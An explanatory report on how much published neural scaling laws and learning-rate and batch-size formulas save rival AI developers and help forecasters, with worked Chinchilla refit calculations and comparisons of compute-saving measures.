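# How much published scaling laws and hyperparameter rules help rivals and forecasters

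## What developers publish and what it could save a rival

A neural scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It predicts how well a larger model will perform, given its size, the amount of text it trains on and the computing power used to train it. Since 2020, companies and academics have published many such formulas for language models, along with rules for choosing training settings. A company trying to catch up with the leaders can use both to plan its own training run, and forecasters of AI progress use the formulas to project how well models trained with next year's computing budgets will perform. Which group gains more depends in large part on how many experiments the formulas let a company skip when it could have done them itself.

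### Why small runs stand in for the big one

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of training as maximizing the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct tokens. The loss is the negative of that sum divided by the number of tokens, measured in nats per token, so a lower loss is better. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 13.5%, and at 1.9, about 15%.

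Three numbers describe the size of a training run: the number of parameters N (the model's adjustable values), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a standard dense transformer, the design behind most language models, C is roughly 6ND. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. According to *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to scaling laws for particle physicists, a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

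Before the run starts, the developer also has to choose the hyperparameters. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each correction, and the batch size sets how much text each correction is averaged over. If the learning rate is too high, the loss can rise out of control, and if it is too low, the run ends before the model has learned as much as its budget allowed. The best values change as runs get larger, so the developer can't rely on the settings from last year's smaller model.

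Developers cannot afford to try several settings at full size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) observed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper behind the "Chinchilla" scaling law, that it is "typically only feasible to train these large models once". If a developer spends a fraction f of its budget C on tuning, only (1 − f)C remains for the final model, and a single full-size trial run would use half the budget. Repeated attempts also take time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that runs longer than roughly nine months do not make economic sense.

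Developers therefore experiment on small models and extrapolate. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) is a recent example for training on a limited stock of text. It uses grid searches over small runs to find the best settings at each size, then fits power laws in dataset size, model size and number of passes over the data to the results. Those laws gave near-optimal settings for a run with 16 times the compute.

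Searching for good settings can cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. The rest of the spending covers the search for settings, but also synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. It is the most that all disclosures together could save a rival, and scaling formulas could account for only part of that saving.

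### Four layers of a published scaling result

Papers on scaling contain findings that vary in how ready they are to use, and Hoffmann and colleagues published the full range. Their qualitative finding was that the large models of the day had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on, and that developers should increase model size and data together. A competitor could act on that after hearing it in a single sentence at a conference.

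The paper also gives the functional form and a method for fitting it. Loss behaves like a constant plus one term that shrinks as N grows and another that shrinks as D grows, and an experimenter can estimate the terms by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. A reader can do the same on their own data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their numbers to over 400 training runs, which a reader can skip if the numbers carry over. Finally, the paper gives a ready-made setting. For the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, the paper recommended a far smaller model, and DeepMind tested the advice by training one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. A rival with the same compute budget could copy that model size and token count.

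The more specific a published result is, from a general finding to an exact setting, the less work it leaves for the reader and the more it assumes that the reader's project resembles the publisher's. Fitted coefficients depend on the architecture, the data and the task, and, as *How to scale your HEP ML models* stresses, on how well the experimenters tuned each run. In the guide's comparison, published exponents for the growth of the best batch size with training tokens range from 0.33 to 0.82, partly because the studies used different optimizers. A rival who copies one of those numbers may not save any work. Rules from theory such as μP, which keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as a model widens, are most similar to the functional forms, since the user still has to find a base value on a small model.

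According to the same guide, a scaling study can predict the loss that a given budget will reach, or the recipe (size, shape, learning rate, batch size) that reaches it. A forecaster mainly wants the loss, while a rival needs the recipe, and a paper can give one in detail and omit the other. Almost no paper records failed attempts. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained its small open model SmolLM3, says that published research shows only what worked. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, tests and debugging for that model took more than 160,000 GPU-hours, over half as many as the final run.

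### Architecture and data as the alternatives

Developers can also disclose or withhold other information that could help a rival, such as details of a model's architecture and training data. Architecture covers the design of the layers, including where the normalization steps go, how the attention mechanism lets the model draw on earlier text, and whether the model is a mixture of experts (a network that splits some layers into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token). Data covers the sources of the text, the filtering that removes duplicates and junk, and the mixture, meaning how much web text, code and mathematics the model sees and in what order. SmolLM3, for instance, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages, each with a different mixture.

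van Duijn and colleagues note that commercial developers seldom release every element of a model and its training, because they want to keep a competitive edge, while projects such as OLMo and Pythia publish the whole pipeline. Releasing a model's weights reveals most of its architecture, since users need to know how the layers fit together to run it. But the weights don't come with a list of data sources or filters, or with the learning-rate schedule.

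Architecture and data secrets also differ from formulas in that a rival may not know to look for them, which is a reason to think they are more valuable. Any competent team knows that it must choose a learning rate and roughly how to look for one, so a published formula often replaces a search that the team could have planned. The same team may have no idea that a particular attention variant or filtering trick exists, so a published design may give it something it would never have searched for.

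### Three ways to measure a saving

The simplest measure is search compute avoided, which is the FLOP or GPU-hours of experiments that the rival no longer needs to run. Calendar time avoided is how many days sooner the rival finishes its model. The two savings are not proportional because a laboratory can run hundreds of small tests at once, but it must run tests one after another when each depends on the last.

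The compute-equivalent gain measures what a disclosure does for the final model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined it for improvements to finished models, such as teaching one to use a calculator, and the definition carries over to training methods:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and record its performance.
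2. Train another with the same C and the improvement, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the better performance without the improvement.
4. The gain is C′/C.

If a run using 100 units of compute with a new method matches a run using 150 units with the old one, the gain is 1.5. Because the gain can vary with scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat it as a function of compute in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They conclude that some of the largest historical improvements helped developers with large compute budgets much more than those with small ones.

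An invented example shows how much the measures can disagree. Suppose a rival plans a final run of 100 units of compute, and another developer might publish a formula for learning rate and batch size, an attention design, or a data recipe.

Without the formula, the rival would launch 200 small runs at once, using 0.1 units each, and find the same settings after ten days. Without the attention design, it would run five successive rounds of tests, each taking one unit and twenty days, and end up with a slightly worse design. Without the data recipe, it would work on filters for thirty days, using two units, and settle for a noticeably poorer corpus.

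| Disclosure | Search compute avoided | Calendar time avoided | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate and batch-size formula | 20 units | 10 days | 1.0 |
| Attention design | 5 units | 100 days | 1.1 |
| Data recipe | 2 units | 30 days | 1.5 |

Of the three disclosures, the formula saves a rival the most GPU-hours of search, but it ranks last on every other measure, including how soon the rival catches up. It still falls short when the gain is converted into compute, because a factor of 1.5 on a 100-unit run is worth 50 units, more than double the formula's 20.

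If the rival's final run used only 10 units, a 20-unit search would make no sense. Without the formula, the rival would guess its settings and accept a worse result. The formula would therefore save no search compute, but it would improve the final run. If bad guesses would have wasted a tenth of that run, the gain is a factor of about 1.1. An analyst who credits the formula with both saving the search and improving the model would count its benefit twice.

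### What the rival would have known anyway

The example already relies on the assumption that does most of the work in any such estimate, which is what the rival would have done without the disclosure. Call the disclosure K, and call everything else the rival knows, or would find out in time, B. The saving is then

saving = cost(B) − cost(B + K),

where each cost is what the rival must spend, in compute or in days, to reach the same performance. B includes earlier papers, whatever new employees remember from their last job, and the results of tests the rival would run in any case. The cost with the disclosure includes checking K on the rival's own data, which a careful team will do before it stakes its one big run on somebody else's exponent.

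This idea appeared earlier in the debate on misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders depends partly on whether people outside the scientific community would discover the same thing independently. The benefit to an attacker also depends on the knowledge and computing power it already has, so a state may gain little from a paper that would help an amateur. *Distillation of The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a reader's summary, makes that point about text generation. By the same reasoning, later publications on scaling laws tend to help rivals less. The tenth published learning-rate formula for dense transformers helps a rival only by what it adds to the other nine, which may be close to nothing.

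A rival trying to find the formulas from scratch could use small models but might have to train many of them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single GPU. The fit became accurate only when they tried 256 combinations of hyperparameters per model size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, with 16 it was too noisy to estimate, and with 64 it appeared but extrapolated poorly. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. The share of randomly chosen settings that landed within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

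That result makes published fits less valuable for two reasons. A patient newcomer can rediscover a law on modest hardware, and a roughly right setting does less harm in a larger model than in a tiny one. But the largest model in the experiment had 268 million parameters, about 260 times fewer than Chinchilla, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when extrapolating the loss. To get from a law fitted on small models to a trustworthy prediction for large ones, a newcomer would need a series of increasingly expensive runs, so published results from those runs would help it most.

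"Rival" therefore covers two different cases. A newcomer with little compute has a small B and a small budget, so a given search uses a larger share of what it has. A frontier laboratory already has its own fits, on its own architecture and data, and may learn nothing from a public formula except that a competitor agrees. But if a disclosure improves its final run, the gain applies to far more compute. Budgets differ widely. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and development compute at $4.1 billion, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai over roughly comparable twelve-month periods.

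If followers could rely on what leaders publish, they should spend less on experiments and a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and did not really find it. MiniMax fits, with 22.6% going to final runs, but its share falls to about 12% without its video models. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Both Chinese companies worked when scaling laws and hyperparameter formulas were freely available, yet each spent several times as much on other research compute as on its final runs. This evidence proves little, since it covers only three companies and has wide error bars, but it counts against the idea that public formulas had made experiments unnecessary.

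Training time also limits how much a rival gains from published methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a follower who learned a leader's methods on the day of release would still need a new training run of, say, three months, during which the leader moves on. It also notes that well-funded laboratories themselves learn from the published literature. Nearly all of this evidence concerns public recipes and companies that release their models. For frontier companies that keep their models closed, there is an outside estimate of OpenAI's total research budget, but it doesn't break out spending on the kind of search that a published formula could replace.

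## Rules for dividing compute between model size and data

The most influential published scaling laws help a developer divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens to stay within budget. OpenAI researchers published a rule for this split in 2020, and DeepMind researchers published a conflicting one in 2022. Others have since refitted both and found mistakes in each. Their corrections let us work out which parts of a published fit a rival could have copied safely, and what it would have lost by copying the rest. The evidence comes from published recipes, mostly for dense transformers, because closed frontier developers rarely publish comparable fits for their current models.

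### The loss formula and its optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues described the final loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. With α = 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth.

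The best split for a given C follows in four steps:

1. Use the budget to remove D. Since D = C/(6N), the loss becomes L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β.
2. Set the slope with respect to N to zero: −αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0.
3. Multiply by N and put D back in. This gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so at the optimum one per cent more parameters lowers the loss by as much as one per cent more tokens.
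4. Solve for N and D. The optimum is N* = G·(C/6)^a and D* = (1/G)·(C/6)^b, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)), a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β).

The exponents a and b add up to one and depend only on α and β, so a developer can learn how fast to grow the model without knowing A or B. To find the actual size, the developer needs α, β, A and B, but not E, which drops out in the second step. A forecaster does need E, because L*, the loss of the best model at each budget, falls towards E as compute grows. The gap L* − E shrinks in proportion to C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β). A fit that estimates E poorly can therefore still be good enough for choosing a model size, but too poor for predicting a loss.

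### Two laws with conflicting advice

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. Their exponents were 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens. A developer following these exponents with a thousand times more compute would build a model about 155 times larger and train it on about 6.5 times as much text.

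In their 400-odd training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues varied the model size from 70 million to about 16 billion parameters and the amount of text from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each of a family of model sizes for four different lengths, found which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted power laws to the winners. This gave a = 0.50.
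- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Plotting loss against size gives an IsoFLOP profile, a valley whose lowest point marks the best size. The lowest points gave a = 0.49.
- They fitted the five unknowns in the loss formula to the final losses of all these runs at once. This gave a = 0.46.

By any of these estimates, model size and data should grow at about the same rate. If the exponents are equal, a thousand times more compute calls for a model about 32 times larger and about 32 times more data. DeepMind trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each, one with 2.80 billion parameters, close to its own recommendation, and one with 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

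The three estimates differ only slightly, but the differences grow at large budgets. For the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher, the first method recommended 67 billion parameters and the third 40 billion. DeepMind chose a size near the upper end of that range for its test model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task and scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

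That was strong evidence that Gopher, with four times as many parameters, was too large. It didn't show whether 40 billion parameters would have been better than 70 billion, because DeepMind trained no third model at that budget. Gopher's budget was also almost 200 times the largest one in the IsoFLOP profiles. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the trend bent slightly as models grew, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large budgets.

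### Why the two laws disagreed

DeepMind attributed the discrepancy to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run. Results taken early in that schedule came before the rate had fallen, so they made short training look worse than it was. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that the schedule had little effect on the best split.

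Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the method one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two public datasets. The exponent a fell at every step:

| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 |
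| Final layer included in the compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The final layer of a language model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer out when counting compute. In Porian and colleagues' models, it accounts for about 10% of the compute in the largest models and about 90% in the smallest, so omitting it changes the slope of the trend.

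Warm-up is the opening stretch of a training run, when the learning rate rises to its peak. Kaplan's lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. Small models with small budgets should have finished training before then, but they were trained longer to get past the warm-up, so their optimal token counts came out too high. As budgets grew, the optimal token count therefore seemed to rise slowly, and most of the extra compute appeared to belong in model size. The batch size caused a similar problem because, at half a million tokens per batch, the best small models got only a few hundred weight updates in total.

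In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that the Chinchilla formula was true and calculated what Kaplan's team would have seen. Kaplan's team had counted only the parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into vectors. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model, but they make up half of a model with about 20 million total parameters. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes, left out the embeddings and fitted a power law. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the Chinchilla coefficients they used. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

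Pearce and Song agree with Porian and colleagues that Kaplan's way of counting pushed the exponent up, but the two groups differ on how much of the gap it explains. Kaplan's raw result was 0.88, and the well-known 0.73 came from a later adjustment for batch size. Pearce and Song get close to 0.73 without considering warm-up. Porian and colleagues account for both numbers, and they got 0.717 when they kept Kaplan's counting and long warm-up but tuned the other settings. Their experiments also used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's, so their account is better supported.

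A rival with enough compute for a Gopher-sized run saves hardly any of it by copying Porian and colleagues' exponent instead of fitting its own. One of their fits took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, and the search for good batch sizes and learning rates took another 2.04 × 10^20. Together that is about 0.06% of the compute used to train Gopher, and about an eighth of what DeepMind used for a single run at the top of its IsoFLOP profiles. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the fit predicted a model size within 15% of the one DeepMind used.

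The list of mistakes to avoid is harder to replace. Kaplan's team had ample compute for such a fit and still got a misleading answer, which other developers then used to size their own models. Porian and colleagues point out that these errors all shrink as models grow, because the final layer becomes a small share of the total and any fixed warm-up becomes short relative to the training run. The errors therefore do the most damage to a newcomer that can only run small tests.

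### Errors in the Chinchilla coefficients

DeepMind's third method also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to repeat the fit, but they had to recover the data first because DeepMind hadn't released it. One figure in DeepMind's paper showed each run as a dot, whose position gave the compute and model size and whose colour gave the loss. The PDF stored the dots as vector graphics, so the researchers could extract the exact position and colour of each one. They recovered 245 runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01, and set aside five with oddly high losses. A developer that publishes a detailed plot may therefore be publishing much of the data behind it.

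| Coefficients | A | B | E | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 406.4 | 410.7 | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Published, unrounded | 406.4 | 410.7 | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Refit | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

The unrounded values come from comments that DeepMind left in the source file of its paper. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, because D is so large.

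Even the unrounded numbers fit the recovered data worse than they should. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all runs when it should have added them, and its fitting software stopped before reaching the best values. The same fault produced a suspiciously narrow confidence interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. DeepMind's team confirmed the problem.

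The refit raises a to about 0.51, which brings the third method into line with the other two. It implies that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original coefficients implied roughly 70. The refit's estimates are still uncertain. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half of the estimate, and for a run of 10^26 FLOP the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

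### What the errors would cost at Gopher's budget

Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP shows how much these differences matter in practice. The formula for N* uses C/6, which is 9.6 × 10^22. With the rounded coefficients:

- αA = 0.34 × 406.4 = 138.2 and βB = 0.28 × 410.7 = 115.0, so αA/βB = 1.202.
- α + β = 0.62, so G = 1.202^(1/0.62) = 1.345.
- a = 0.28/0.62 = 0.4516, and (9.6 × 10^22)^0.4516 = 2.39 × 10^10.
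- N* = 1.345 × 2.39 × 10^10 = 3.22 × 10^10, or 32.2 billion parameters.
- D* = 9.6 × 10^22 / 3.22 × 10^10 = 2.98 × 10^12, or about 3 trillion tokens.

The same steps with the other coefficients give:

| Coefficients | G | a | Best N | Best D | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.345 | 0.452 | 32.2 billion | 2.98 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 1.300 | 0.456 | 40.3 billion | 2.38 trillion | 59 |
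| Refit | 0.120 | 0.513 | 72.2 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 |

A rival that copied the paper's rounded coefficients would have built a model with 32.2 billion parameters, less than half the 72.2 billion that is optimal under the refit. In the refit's loss formula, the two penalty terms are 0.1068 and 0.0570 for the smaller model, a total of 0.1638, and 0.0806 and 0.0766 for the larger one, a total of 0.1572. The smaller model's loss is therefore higher by less than 0.007 nats.

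Closing this tiny gap takes a lot of compute because loss falls so slowly with scale. With the refit's α and β, γ = 0.178, and the best penalty at budget C shrinks as C^(−0.178). An optimal model would reach a penalty of 0.1638 with (0.1638/0.1572)^(−1/0.178) = 0.795 of the budget. The rival would therefore have wasted about 20% of its compute, which means it would have used 26% more than it needed for the loss it got. "A quarter" is a fair description only of the second figure. With the unrounded coefficients, the waste would have been 11% of the budget.

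Following the older approach to sizing wasted more compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the refit's formula, an optimally sized model could have matched its loss with about half the compute. This estimate is rougher, because the formula comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters and fits poorly when there are very few tokens per parameter. But it suggests that knowing large models needed far more data helped a rival more than having the correct coefficients.

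Moderate errors in model size also waste fairly little compute. On the refit's curve, a model twice or half the best size wastes about 16% of the compute budget, and one that is 30% too large wastes under 3%. This helps rivals with imprecise formulas, although even a small percentage is a lot of compute at the frontier. If a developer with 10^26 FLOP aims for the middle of the range from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter and the best ratio is at one end, it wastes about 11% of the run, or 19 times the compute used to train Gopher.

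### Later tests of the formula

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the layer sizes in the same table. Refitting with the standard counts, or with a third set that came closer to DeepMind's own, still gave about 20 tokens per parameter.

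Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the parameter counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the recommended number of tokens per parameter, but that number still stayed steady as compute grew. Adding a constant to every count made the recommendation shift with compute, because the same amount is a much larger fraction of a small model than of a big one. Kaplan's way of counting had introduced this second kind of error. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can keep relying on Chinchilla's advice, but their tests support only the narrower claim that the result is robust to errors in the parameter counts. They reused DeepMind's runs and changed nothing else, so they did not test whether the result holds for another developer's data or architecture.

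In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with one of their own on five published sets of training runs: DeepMind's, Porian and colleagues', one with repeated data, one with very long training, and Farseer, a large recent open set. They fitted both formulas to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the losses of the tenth that used the most, which they had kept out of the fit. The Chinchilla formula's typical error was 2.3% on DeepMind's runs, 2.2% on Farseer and close to 10% on two of the other sets. The new formula cut the error to 0.8% on DeepMind's runs and 0.5% on Farseer. It has eight adjustable numbers to Chinchilla's five, and it separates the number of different examples from the total number seen, so it can represent a model that overfits because it sees the same text too often.

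*Skaling* (2026) also compares Chinchilla's formula with a new one on the Farseer runs. Fitted to the full set, the two are about equally accurate at the farthest extrapolation, with errors of 2.46 for Chinchilla's and 2.32 for the new one, in the same units. Fitted to only an L-shaped subset, Chinchilla's error rises to 9.82 and the new formula's falls to 1.57. The choice of formula seems to matter most to someone extrapolating from only a few well-placed runs.

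These errors matter more to a forecaster than to a rival. Under the refit's formula, a 2.3% error in predicted loss at Gopher's budget would be as large as the effect of changing compute by a factor of four to seven. A rival could still use the same formula to choose a sensible model size if the error were similar for every size, because adding 0.05 to every predicted loss wouldn't change which size has the lowest.

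### What survives a change of data, tokenizer or architecture

The exponent a varies little between datasets. DeepMind repeated its IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets and got 0.50 for C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 for code from GitHub, compared with 0.49 for its own mixture, MassiveText. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported exponents of 0.5243 for model size and 0.4757 for data in its DeepSeek LLM paper (2024). Some theoretical work on simplified networks derives an exponent of exactly 0.5.

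The one outlier is DeepSeek's a = 0.578 on OpenWebText2. DeepSeek attributed it to the dataset's higher quality, reasoning that with better text, more of any additional compute should go to model size. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suspect that DeepSeek had to repeat text, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens, but neither explanation has been confirmed.

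A rival could use this stability to save money by finding the best model size on its own data at a small budget, then scaling up with a published exponent. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, exponents of 0.49 and 0.53 give model sizes that differ by about 32%, which on the refit's curve wastes less than 3% of the final run. Using 0.578 when the true exponent was 0.49 would waste about 12%.

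The coefficients A and B are less portable because changing the tokenizer alone can change them. Suppose a new tokenizer packs the same text into 20% fewer tokens, and the model learns equally well from it. Each token now carries more information, so the loss per token rises by a quarter, and the same D represents more text. The exponents stay the same, but A, B and E all change. With the refit's exponents, the formula for N* gives a best model about 12% larger, and the best number of tokens per parameter falls by about a fifth. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore assumes a tokenizer similar to DeepMind's. A tokenizer may also affect how well the model learns, which would change the coefficients further.

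Architecture can change even the exponent. Porian and colleagues cite a value of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, so their optimal amount of training data grows much faster with compute than their optimal model size. The evidence for transformers is mixed. The developers of MiniCPM, a small Chinese language model, found that they needed far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind had, and attributed the difference to improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements, but their result was close to DeepMind's. Bryant and Liu advise refitting a scaling formula whenever the architecture, the training recipe or the way of counting parameters changes.

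In a mixture-of-experts model, N could mean the parameters used for each token or the total. Compute depends on the first, while the capacity to store what the model has learned depends more on the second. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose both, along with the number of tokens, but the two-variable formula has only one variable for model size. Clark and colleagues (2022) included the number of experts in their law, but Hoffmann and colleagues noted that Clark's team, like Kaplan's, had trained every model on the same number of tokens. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar and colleagues, 2025) treats the share of idle parameters as another variable to optimize. A rival building a mixture of experts can still use the IsoFLOP method, but it can't reuse A, B or the 20-token rule from a dense model.

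### Why developers train past the optimum

The compute-optimal split minimizes only the cost of training, but developers also pay to run the model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper to run. Developers therefore often overtrain, which means training a model smaller than the optimal size on more text. SmolLM3, with about 3 billion parameters, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens, or over 3,700 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

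By the refit, an optimal model with the same loss as the 32-billion-parameter model trained on Gopher's budget would have about 64 billion parameters and take 4.58 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is 1.18 × 10^23 FLOP less. But the smaller model saves about 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP on every token in use because it has 32 billion fewer parameters, so it makes up for the additional training after about 1.8 trillion tokens. A rival that chose the smaller model by copying the rounded coefficients might therefore have used less compute overall if its product became popular.

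The optimum is still useful as a starting point for working out how much additional training a smaller model needs. That calculation also requires knowing how loss changes away from the optimum, which the full formula provides but the rule of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't. Gadre and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to heavily overtrained models, with up to about 640 tokens per parameter, so public data also covers part of the range beyond the optimum.

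The cost of data also affects the best model size and number of passes over the data. Bryant and Liu worked out a case in which each new example becomes a thousand times more expensive relative to compute, as might happen when switching from web text to material written by experts. With a fixed total budget, the best model becomes about 20 times smaller, and the number of passes over the same data rises from about 3 to about 1,250. They chose some of the constants for illustration, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

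Because developers weigh all of these factors, an outsider who learned a closed model's size and token count couldn't infer its developer's scaling law. The same two numbers could result from a different scaling-law fit, a shortage of data, or an expectation of very heavy use.

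## Learning-rate and batch-size formulas fitted from experiments

After choosing a model size and a token count, a developer still needs to set a peak learning rate and a batch size. Several research groups have published formulas for both, fitted to large grids of training runs. These formulas are among the easiest scaling results to use, since a rival only has to plug in its own model size and token count. But for a model with 70 billion parameters, they give learning rates that differ by a factor of about 3.5 and batch sizes that differ by a factor of almost 5. How much a rival gains by copying one therefore depends on how much a wrong setting harms training. Most of the evidence comes from open research on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

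### From a grid of small runs to a formula

Researchers usually work in four steps:

1. Choose several combinations of N and D. For each one, train the same model many times, with a different pair of learning rate and batch size each time.
2. Find the best pair for each combination. Single runs are noisy and the grid is coarse, so many researchers fit a smooth, bowl-shaped surface to the losses and take its lowest point.
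3. Plot the best values on logarithmic scales. If they lie near a straight line, fit log η = log c + a·log N + b·log D, where η is the learning rate. This is the same as the power law η = c·N^a·D^b. Do the same for the batch size.
4. Predict the best settings for a larger run that played no part in the fit, and check them with a grid search at that size.

The grid of learning rates and batch sizes has to be wide enough to contain the optimum. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) spaced learning rates by a factor of √2 and batch sizes by a factor of two, and extended each grid until the best run was no longer on its edge. It then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters at the predicted settings.

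Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted formulas to models with 47 million to 983 million parameters. They used a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, holding the learning rate constant for most of each run and lowering it over the last fifth. This schedule lets researchers get results for many token counts from one long run, by branching off at each count and finishing with a short decay. The group estimates that this roughly halved its costs. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, the formulas' predictions differed from the best learning rate in the grid by 37% on average and from the best batch size by 22%. Both errors were smaller than one grid step, since neighbouring values differed by a factor of two.

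The fourth step can take a lot of compute. To map a single test point for Step Law, the best-known formula, researchers trained 120 models of about a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. That took roughly 7.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 13% of the compute DeepMind used for Gopher.

### Why the best batch grows with training

At each step, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the parameters) averages over one batch of text to estimate which change to them would lower the loss. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, so doubling the batch lets the model learn almost as much in half as many steps. Once the estimate is good, a bigger batch mostly just uses more text per step. The critical batch size marks the change from the first case to the second.

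Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, gives the standard equation, which dates from 2018. If a model needs K steps and D tokens to reach a certain loss, then

(K/K_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1,

where K_min is the fewest steps that could reach that loss and D_min the fewest tokens. The critical batch size is D_min/K_min. A run at exactly that batch size takes 2K_min steps and 2D_min tokens, twice the minimum of each. A rival in a hurry can go above the critical size and pay in compute, and one short of compute should stay below it.

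In sweeps with AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, the loss rises when the batch size becomes very small. This contradicts the equation above, which implies that the smallest possible batch always saves the most tokens. Researchers therefore also fit the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed number of tokens.

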